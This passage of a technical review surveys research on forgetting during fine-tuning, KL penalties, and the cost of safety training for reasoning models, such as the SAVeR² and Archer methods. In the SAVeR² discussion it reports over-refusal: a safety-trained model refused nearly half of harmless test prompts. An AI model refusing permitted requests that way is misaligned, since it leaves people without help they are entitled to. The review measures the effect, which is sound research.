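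Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*, which first appeared a month after *RL's Razor*, but they found a weaker link between drift and forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen assistants, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, MMLU, or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of mathematics problems and two safety datasets. SFT on MMLU raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and left the average essentially unchanged.

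The explicit KL penalty contributed little. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero, and found similar trade-offs except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. This supports using a loose penalty on some behaviors, at least when the training is on-policy and a program can check the answers. It also gives developers less reason to rely on a small uniform penalty to preserve everything else.

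Across all their models, methods and tasks, drift and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. Much of the relation seems to come from the large gap between RL and SFT. The two smaller models that trained on MMLU show how it breaks down:

| Model | Training | Drift (KL) | Average loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
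| | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 points |

GRPO had the least drift and the least forgetting in both models. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with less drift caused more forgetting.

The rows for SFT on the model's own answers fit the theory poorly. In principle, correct answers sampled from the starting model form the distribution closest to that model among those that are always correct, so training on them should have caused little forgetting. It probably caused more because the researchers sampled only five answers to each question and then trained on the correct ones for two passes, which pulls the model toward those particular wordings. When they had two Qwen models write new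 answers before every pass, SFT reached about the same accuracy as SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. A developer could therefore get much of RL's protection against forgetting by having the model write new training answers periodically.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used the same combination as *RL's Razor*, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions. The RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model even though it had drifted further. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (the components that move information between words) that the original model had used for the task, while the SFT model kept 52%. But the RL run started from the SFT model, so this is not a clean replication of *RL's Razor*, and it covers only one model.

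*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that drift tracked the loss of common-sense ability when models learned Countdown by evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and combines those that score well. It found no association under GRPO. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more support to the original claim. The further models drifted during fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the lower they scored on both safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit from size when they compared SFT on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

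A theorem in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) helps explain these disagreements. It shows that drift on the *old* task's prompts limits how much of that task a model can forget. By Pinsker's inequality, for example, a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most √(KL/2), so a drift of 0.02 nats per answer can lower the score by at most 10 percentage points. Drift on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless they resemble the old ones. Large drift also doesn't necessarily mean forgetting, since a model that rephrases all its answers may drift by many nats and lose nothing. This could explain how an RL model can drift further than an SFT model and still remember more.

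Drift on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, especially for telling a gentle training method from a destructive one, but it is a poor way to rank similar runs by how much they forget. A developer who loosens the penalty on drift in refusals would learn more about the risk to factual knowledge by measuring drift on factual questions than on refusals.

### Which abilities go first

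Both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* mostly average over the older benchmarks, so their results don't show whether knowledge, truthfulness or instruction following suffers most. The exception is conversation, which *Retaining by Doing* tested with AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the comparisons before training. It won none after SFT on Countdown, a task unrelated to conversation, and 42.0% after RL on the same task.

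Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, give separate scores. They taught four assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters from 5,000 news-style articles describing invented changes in the world, then tested the new facts and older abilities. The averages over the four models work out as follows, in percent:

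| | New facts | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 37.0 | 81.0 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.0 | 33.2 | 68.5 | 33.7 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 35.5 | 33.8 | 70.6 | 37.5 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning, settings chosen to limit losses | 35.3 | 37.5 | 78.0 | 45.1 | 76.8 |
| Distillation, settings chosen to limit losses | 42.2 | 38.2 | 77.5 | 44.5 | 74.2 |

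Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by about 4 points. Instruction following and mathematics scores each fell by about 13 points, and programming scores by nearly 11. The MMLU-Pro loss ranged from nothing in one model to almost 8 points in another.

The abilities that post-training had improved most also declined most. Across benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later decline at 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the four models and at 0.56 in the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls an assistant back toward its pretrained version. Qwen3-8B's results on MMLU-Pro don't fit this conclusion. The base version scores 47.4% and the assistant 34.7%, but fine-tuning on the articles lowered the assistant's score to 26.9%, further from the base.

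These benchmarks don't cover refusals or honesty norms. If the pattern extends to them, those behaviors would be especially easy to lose in later training. A loose penalty might help a model learn them, but the developer would then have a reason to keep them close to how they are in the newer checkpoint. The old factual knowledge would need less protection than the proposal suggests, although calibration could still get worse without changing the benchmark scores.

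The same experiments give another reason to doubt that drift on the training data reliably predicts forgetting. For the invented news, models that had drifted further tended to lose more instruction-following and mathematical ability, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. For a set of biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

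### When the facts need to change

A tight penalty on changes to factual knowledge preserves old errors and also makes new facts harder to learn. In the experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, adding a KL penalty with β at 0.1 reduced the average score on new facts from 39.0% to 35.5%, and most of the loss in instruction following remained. The effect varied by model. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting but cut the score on new facts from 44.6% to 37.4%.

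Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, worked better. Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for the setting that taught the most new facts without lowering scores on instruction following, mathematics or code by more than about 5 points. The models then learned about as many facts as they had with the penalty at the original learning rate. The losses on those three tests were small partly because the tests were used to choose the learning rate, but scores on MMLU-Pro, which was not used in that choice, also recovered.

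A KL penalty can work better with *replay*, which mixes material resembling the model's earlier training into the new data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports almost no forgetting with β at 0.01, though the model learned the new task slightly less well. With β at 0.001, the model learned the new task as well as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average.

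The most successful method in the table keeps the KL divergence but gives the reference model new information. Suppose an article opens by announcing a company's new chief executive and later describes her plans. A frozen copy of the assistant receives the opening as context and predicts the later sentence word by word. The model in training receives only the later sentence and has to match those predictions, which it can do only by learning the information in the opening. This distillation taught more new facts than unrestricted fine-tuning, 42.2% against 39.0%, and preserved far more of the older abilities. A developer who wants to keep factual behavior close to an old model can therefore update the facts and still use the old model as the reference.

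Reinforcement learning has a different difficulty with new facts, since a model cannot be rewarded for an answer it never gives. Chen and colleagues saw a version of this in a simulation with bell curves. RL preserved old knowledge when the new target was close to something the model already did, but the model began to forget when the target was far away. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, a report on a family of medical models, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case in a pilot experiment. They invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and asked a model for the most powerful medicine of 2026. The model received a reward of 0.5 for repeating what the example answers said about the drug, and 1 for also recognizing that it was fictitious.

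Ordinary RL failed because the model never produced the name. Mixing example answers into the RL data did not help either, because that method updates each word roughly in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, so the model learns almost nothing from the least familiar words. OnePO, the method from *HuatuoGPT-3*, rescales the updates for these words, and with it the model learned the fact in 7 steps.

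The team then repeated the pilot with a KL term in the loss (coefficient 0.001), a KL penalty on the reward (0.01), or both. The model learned the fact in 7 or 8 steps. At the fifth step, the typical probability of each token in the drug's name was 10% with both penalties and 36% with neither. By the eighth step, these probabilities had risen to 96% and 99%. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the model failed to learn the fact within 100 steps. The fact's low probability was a much greater obstacle than the penalties.

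But these penalties were weak. At a β of 0.01, an answer that starts at one in a billion needs a reward lead of only 0.21 to reach even odds, well below the 0.5 that the fact received. At 0.1 it needs 2.1, more than the reward could provide, and a β of 5, as in the earlier date example, would have blocked the new fact. The pilot therefore shows that a model can learn a fact under a weak penalty, but it did not test the proposal's tight penalty. It also involved only one fact, and *HuatuoGPT-3*'s main experiments used no KL penalty.

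The model in the pilot learned a false fact, and the penalties barely delayed this. A KL penalty depends on how improbable a statement was under the old model, so it penalizes a correction as much as an equally improbable falsehood. Even training on true statements can make a model less honest, as in *TruthRL*, where SFT on correct answers increased hallucination.

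## Experiments on what alignment training costs

The *alignment tax* is the ability a model loses when its developers train it to be helpful, harmless or honest. The proposal to vary the penalty by behavior depends on this tax being avoidable. A developer can safely leave refusal free to change only if a model can learn to refuse without changing its knowledge and reasoning.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

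RLHF made InstructGPT more truthful but worse at reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for models with 175 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
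| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers) | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

For the last column, OpenAI added a term to the penalized objective:

γ · E[ ln π(x) ]

Here x is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight of the term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding the term recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Labelers liked the model's answers about as much as they did without it. The term helped less when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the RLHF model scored 13.1, and the RLHF model trained with the added term scored only 15.2.

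Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues removed the pretraining text from the training of their 1.3-billion-parameter model and penalized divergence from the pretrained model more heavily. They raised the penalty's weight, β, in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on new prompts fell sharply. When they mixed in pretraining text, giving it a weight, γ, of at least 20 reversed the losses at this size, and 27.8 worked well for every size up to 175 billion parameters.

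The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty covers the model's answers to customers' prompts, more than half of which were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Raising β limits how much those answers change but protects reading comprehension only indirectly. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. This suggests that, for preserving factual knowledge, the choice of prompts for the penalty matters more than its strength.

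Pretraining text can also hold back behavior that ought to change. In the smallest model, RLHF raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from GPT-3's 31.2% to 54.6%, but adding pretraining text to the training lowered it to 29.7%. In the largest model, adding this text lowered the share by only about four points. A single γ for all behaviors therefore has the same weakness as a single β, because the text that preserves reading comprehension also contains popular misconceptions.

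### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements of the tax in reasoning models. The researchers compared three models that different teams had built by training the same assistant, Qwen-32B-Instruct, to reason at length. This training made all three more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, paired with one of two sets of answers.

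In the first set, DirectRefusal, the model's entire reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal follows. In the second, a sample from a dataset called SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model considers each request at length before it answers. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, in percent:

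| Model | Stage | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | Before reasoning training | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | After reasoning training | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| | With DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| | With SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | After reasoning training | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| | With DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| | With SafeChain | 54.6 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | After reasoning training | 49.5 | 29.5 |
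| | With DirectRefusal | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| | With SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it erased all the models' gains on GPQA from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues also tested s1.1-32B on two sets of mathematics problems. The model's average score across GPQA and the two mathematics sets fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain.

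Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for LIMO cast doubt on this. After SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and gave harmful answers slightly more often, so a gain in refusal can't explain the loss. The DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain, which they suspect is because a closely related model had written the answers. But its rate of harmful answers fell by less than 9 points, so this isn't a clear example of making a model safe with little loss of accuracy either.

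The set-up was also harsh, because neither dataset included harmless questions and nothing penalized drift on other prompts. With DirectRefusal, a model could reduce its training loss by learning to refuse harmful questions or by learning to stop thinking after one sentence on any question, and nothing in the training favored the narrower change.

### A smaller change to the weights

A different way of updating the weights avoids most of this loss, even with the same curt refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, replaced ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that other researchers had developed to make training cheaper. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

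W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The *rank* r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, but rank-1 LoRA adjusts only 10,000. A rank-1 correction can detect one pattern in a layer's input and add one pattern to its output. That could be enough for refusal, because Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls it.

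Full fine-tuning spreads its change over many more directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the change's *stable rank*, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its strengths in each independent direction) divided by the largest squared value. A change along one direction has a stable rank of 1, and a change spread evenly over 50 directions has a stable rank of 50. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal produced a change with a stable rank of about 40 to 100.

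The researchers trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. Some scores fell slightly, such as the 14B model's in programming, and the 7B model's sometimes improved.

They then looked for the smallest update that was sufficient in the 14B model. A rank of 1 gave the best trade-off on competition mathematics and nearly the best on science. Correcting the attention layers as well as the feed-forward layers did not clearly help. In the feed-forward layers, correcting only the up-projection, the matrix that expands the input, worked as well as correcting all three matrices, and better on programming. Correcting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as correcting all of them, but correcting only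 early or late layers worked noticeably worse.

Their theory uses a much simpler model, a linear regression in which the old and new tasks depend on separate input directions. In the new task's data, the old task's directions carry only faint noise. The best solution for the new task alone gives them no weight, so full fine-tuning, if it runs long enough, erases the old task completely. LoRA can't change that many directions. It uses its rank first to fit the new task, and only surplus rank erases parts of the old one. Apart from a term that becomes negligible, the loss on the old task is at most

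C · Δ / D

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the task entirely, Δ is the surplus rank and D is the stable rank of the old task's weights. With a surplus of 2 and a D of 118.5, the highest value in their simulations, the loss is at most 1.7% of C. With a D of 1.2, even a surplus of 1 could erase most of the task. The new task must also be simple, because a rank-1 update can't fit one that needs many directions.

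The theory predicts that LoRA will protect a complex ability such as reasoning better than a simple one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an assistant without reasoning training. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. The result fits the prediction, but this model was also much smaller than the others, and nobody measured the dimension of either ability.

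LoRA limits how much the weights change, but not how much the output changes. A model trained with LoRA can go from rarely refusing harmful requests to almost always refusing them, while its output on mathematics barely changes. The KL divergence on the harmful requests is then large, so a high KL penalty coefficient β applied to every prompt would also have kept the model from learning to refuse.

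### Poor data or drift?

Some of the measured loss may come from models refusing harmless requests rather than losing ability. A common programming test starts the model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it forced fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. They suspect the sentence explains why the SafeChain team found high programming scores after full fine-tuning. If so, those models could still program but had learned to refuse harmless requests, which calls for better refusal training more than for stricter preservation of pretrained knowledge.

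The wording of the training data also makes a large difference. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-7B, to put three safety datasets into its own words, then trained it on either the original or the reworded version. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and answered 38.3% of harmful prompts safely. Afterward, the percentages were:

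| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The two R1-ACT models are equally safe, but one scores twice as high on reasoning. The amount of refusal a model learns therefore does not determine how much ability it loses.

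Curt refusals can't fully explain the damage. R1-ACT's examples work through what the request means, whether it is harmful and how to respond, yet training on their original wording did almost as much damage as training on DirectRefusal. Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to the difference between the training text and what the model would have written itself, and they report that larger shifts went with larger losses. If they are right, poor data and drift are parts of the same explanation, because unfamiliar text moves the model further from its starting point. Rewording DirectRefusal does not separate the effects of data quality and drift, since it also replaces a fixed sentence with more varied reasoning. Even the best version left the model 9 points below its original reasoning score.

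The individual tests again suggest that the model kept some of its knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, its score fell from 28.7% before safety training to 4.3% after training on the original R1-ACT data. Random guessing would score about 10%, and a model that had only forgotten the facts should do no worse than that. This model must therefore often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused or reached the 5,000-token limit.

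Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals. If so little training is enough, five passes through 1,000 examples may do a lot of unnecessary damage.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in an answer safety training needs to change the model. It compares a small Qwen model with the same model given a safety instruction in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, their predictions differed most in the first ten tokens of the answer, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and much less after the thirtieth. SFT gives every token in the example answer equal weight, including the many that have little to do with the decision to refuse.

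In this method, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model. The copy is given an instruction that the model being trained doesn't see. This instruction depends on the kind of request, and on harmless requests it encourages helpfulness. Compared with SFT on fixed answers, the method improved the balance of safety and reasoning. The gains were largest in the smaller models, including 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters. Because the instruction varies with the request, a developer can let refusals change and keep other behavior close to the old model without using two values of β.

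### Recent claims of little or no tax

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim. Its method uses reinforcement learning on both safety and ordinary reasoning problems. On harmful requests, GPT-4o scores the model on whether it recognizes the harm, avoids harmful content in its reasoning and answer, keeps the two consistent, and offers useful advice when it refuses. On mathematics and code, a program checks the answer.

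At each step, the method compares the safety gradient, g_s, with the reasoning gradient, g_r. Each gives the direction in which a small change to the weights improves that objective fastest. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

g_s′ = g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² · g_r

In a model with only two weights, suppose reasoning improves fastest in the direction (0, 1) and safety in the direction (3, −1). Their dot product is −1, so the corrected safety update is (3, 0), which keeps most of the safety gain and no longer works against reasoning. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and for abilities that the reasoning problems represent. It doesn't extend to calibration, for example, unless those problems cover it.

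Sun and colleagues trained three DeepSeek reasoning models. Their average scores on eight safety measures and on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge work out as follows:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Here refusal changed greatly while average ability hardly changed, but scores on some tests fell. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The 14B model lost 3 points on MMLU, the only test in the set that is mainly about knowledge. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

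The gradient correction explains only part of the result. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so the second difference would be about two problems. Leaving out the ordinary reasoning problems gave the same mathematics score but lowered LiveCodeBench to 30.1%. Even plain GRPO with a single safety reward lowered average ability by only 3.8 points in the 7B model and 0.9 in the 14B model. These losses are far smaller than the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost from SFT on DirectRefusal. The models and data differ, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers.

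False refusals were the larger problem. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless test prompts that resemble harmful ones. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training. The 7B model in their main results, which lost almost no ability, has the same safety scores as the version trained without those harmless prompts, so it seems to be the version that refused nearly half of the harmless test prompts. Tests of mathematics and programming don't measure false refusals.

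*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) tests a form of DPO that evaluates a model's reasoning and its answer separately. Without one of its loss terms, the method cut unsafe reasoning from 77.3% to 8.0% and unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.3%. The paper reports that adding this term made the model safer still and preserved its general reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

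### How separable refusal is

The experiments with LoRA, reworded data and SAVeR² support the proposal to let some behaviors change freely, since refusal can change a great deal with little loss on knowledge or reasoning tests. They give less support to the proposal to keep other behaviors close to the pretrained model. None of them shows that a strong KL penalty on factual questions protected knowledge, and raising the KL coefficient β did not restore the abilities InstructGPT had lost. None of these studies reports calibration.

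Reasoning training can also weaken refusal. In Huang and colleagues' models, training meant to teach mathematics and science raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to as much as 60.4%. A developer who lets refusal change freely during such training may lose it without ever rewarding a harmful answer. This is another reason to keep refusal close to the safer checkpoint once the model has learned it.

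Measurements inside models suggest that some conflict between safety and reasoning will remain. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared two directions in a model's activations, one separating refusal from compliance and the other separating correct from incorrect reasoning. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the two pointed slightly against each other from the early or middle layers onward, with an average cosine magnitude of about 0.13. Moving one unit toward better reasoning would therefore move the model about 0.13 units away from safety. Most of that change is unrelated to safety, but the small losses could add up over a long run of reasoning training. The paper also cites a less encouraging finding that switching off the neurons most important for safety damaged reasoning as well.

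## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the penalty by domain or by token

The experiments on the alignment tax separated refusal from reasoning by changing the training data or limiting which weights were updated. A developer can instead vary the penalty, giving each kind of task or each token of an answer its own β. Researchers have tried varying it by task and by token, but almost entirely on mathematics and programming.

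### Different strengths for different domains

*DeepSeek-V3.2* briefly endorses varying the penalty by domain. DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each of six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps with tools), agentic coding and agentic search. It used these specialists to generate training data for the final model. It then trained the final model with thousands of steps of GRPO on a mixture of reasoning, agent and human-alignment tasks, combining them in one stage to avoid the forgetting caused by training on them in turn.

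DeepSeek found that in some domains, such as mathematics, a fairly weak penalty or none could improve performance. It doesn't report the values of β or any scores, and it doesn't name the domains that need a stronger penalty. The finding deserves some weight because DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on post-training, but outsiders can't check it.

Mathematics may have done well with little or no penalty because its reward is more reliable. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas DeepSeek scored general tasks with a generative reward model, a language model that grades each answer against a rubric for that prompt. In theory, a more reliable reward justifies a weaker penalty. If so, the finding partly contradicts the proposal, because factual questions with an answer key would also tolerate a weak penalty, while refusals and honesty, which usually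 depend on someone's judgment, would need a stronger one. But mathematics may instead require the model to change more, and DeepSeek's remark fits that explanation equally well.

### Archer's two penalties

In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply two penalties within a single answer. They argue that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by changing how a model plans and connects its steps, so the tokens that carry facts and basic skills should stay close to the reference model. Their method, Archer, relies on a guess about which tokens those are.

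It does so from the model's uncertainty. The model answers each question 16 times, and Archer calculates the *entropy* of its prediction at every position:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats. If it is evenly split among four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 nats.

Archer then ranks tokens by uncertainty, treating the top 20% in each answer as "reasoning" tokens and the rest as "knowledge" tokens. It ranks each answer separately because some answers are much more uncertain than others. With one threshold for a whole batch, as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a confident answer would count as reasoning.

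Archer sets the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 on knowledge tokens and zero on reasoning tokens. It also varies the *clipping range*, which limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round of updates, using 0.2 for knowledge tokens and 0.5 for reasoning tokens. With a range of 0.2, once the probability of a token in a good answer has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective in that round. Clipping restrains each round separately, unlike the KL penalty, which restrains the total distance from the reference model.

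Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a small reasoning model from DeepSeek and three Qwen3 models, each of which also served as its own reference. They call these base models, but all four had already been through post-training. The average scores, in percent, cover six mathematics tests or two versions of the programming test LiveCodeBench:

| Starting model | Questions | Before | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
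| DeepSeek 1.5B | Mathematics | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| | Programming | 17.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 48.3 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| | Programming | 23.9 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 49.7 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | Mathematics | 53.3 | 68.8 | 74.6 |

Archer beat GRPO in every row, but this version of GRPO had no KL penalty and used nearly the same clipping range for all tokens. The gain could therefore come from the penalty, the clipping or both. Results for the 1.5B model on LiveCodeBench v5 allow a rough separation:

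| | No KL penalty | β = 0.001 on knowledge tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Similar clipping for all tokens | 26.0 | 27.7 |
| Wider clipping for reasoning tokens | 26.6 | 29.4 |

Each change helped somewhat on its own, and the two together helped most. Raising β to 0.005 on knowledge tokens made the model learn too slowly, and the score fell to 26.2, slightly below the 26.6 with no penalty. Without the penalty, the model's entropy dropped quickly and it began to repeat itself.

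These differences are small. The scores are consistent with a test of 279 problems, so the 2.8-point gap between no penalty and the best penalty is about eight problems. The results have no error bars. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered the final score. But their published comparison of penalty strengths varies β only on the knowledge tokens. It doesn't include a run with β = 0.001 on every token, which would directly test whether using two strengths works better than using one.

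Archer works slightly better when it also trains on the knowledge tokens. Removing all updates from these tokens lowered Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 67.1% to 66.0%. The original model scored 48.3%, so updates on the reasoning tokens, the most uncertain fifth, were enough for most of the improvement. This is in line with the earlier finding that RLVR changes relatively few predictions. Narrowing the reasoning group to the most uncertain 10% of tokens lowered the score to 65.8%, and widening it to 30% made almost no difference.

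### What entropy cannot identify

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Archer only on mathematics and programming. They give preserving factual recall as the reason for the stronger penalty, but they did not measure whether Archer preserved it. They describe entropy as "only a heuristic proxy" for a token's role. To check this proxy, they examined 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. The most uncertain tokens were mostly words connected with reasoning, while the least uncertain were mostly related to facts or were word endings.

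The proxy would work badly for calibration. If a model assigns 70% probability to one date and 30% to another, its entropy at that point is 0.61 nats. In a short factual answer, where most words are predictable, the date could easily be among the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Archer would then remove the penalty where the model's uncertainty is well-founded, but keep it on a popular misconception that the model repeats with 99% confidence.

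Archer's entropy rule could also fail on refusals. If a model has a 99% chance of beginning to help with a harmful request, its entropy at that token is low, so Archer would classify the decision to help as knowledge and restrict changes to it, whereas the proposal would leave it free to change.

A β of 0.001 is also far too weak to protect calibration by itself. In the earlier example, where raters favored the more likely date by only 0.2, the optimal policy at this β would multiply that date's odds by e²⁰⁰, making the model almost certain of it. Archer's penalty therefore seems to help by keeping training stable, and it would do little to determine which policy training eventually reaches.

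### Two methods that choose other tokens

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, also remove the penalty from some tokens, but to make reasoning shorter. Their method, TokenProbe, compares each token's log-probability with the average for the answer and divides the difference by the standard deviation. It then finds stretches of about ten tokens where these values are highest, and labels the tokens in them "core" and the rest "redundant".

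TokenProbe always keeps the ordinary KL penalty on core tokens. It also keeps the penalty on redundant tokens unless the answer is over its length limit, when it sets their KL coefficient β to zero and adds a term that makes them less probable. It leaves the training on wrong answers unchanged to avoid rewarding the central steps of a failed argument.

On four mathematics tests, this cut the average answer of Qwen3-8B from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. Part of the benefit may come from the tests' limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which shorter answers are less likely to reach. Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, a law school admission test and GPQA. Its average accuracy was 59.6% before training and 60.6% afterward, with answers about a fifth as long. These tests depend more on knowledge than Archer's do, so the result is mildly reassuring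 about loosening the penalty on selected tokens. It can't show what the selective penalty contributed, because the method also adds pressure for brevity.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, do nearly the reverse of Archer. Their method, EKSFT, is a form of supervised fine-tuning that prepares a model for later reinforcement learning. At each step, it selects the tokens where the model is most uncertain and those where it has already drifted furthest from the reference. At these tokens, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions near the reference, and a second term rewards high entropy. The model learns to imitate the example answer only at the remaining tokens.

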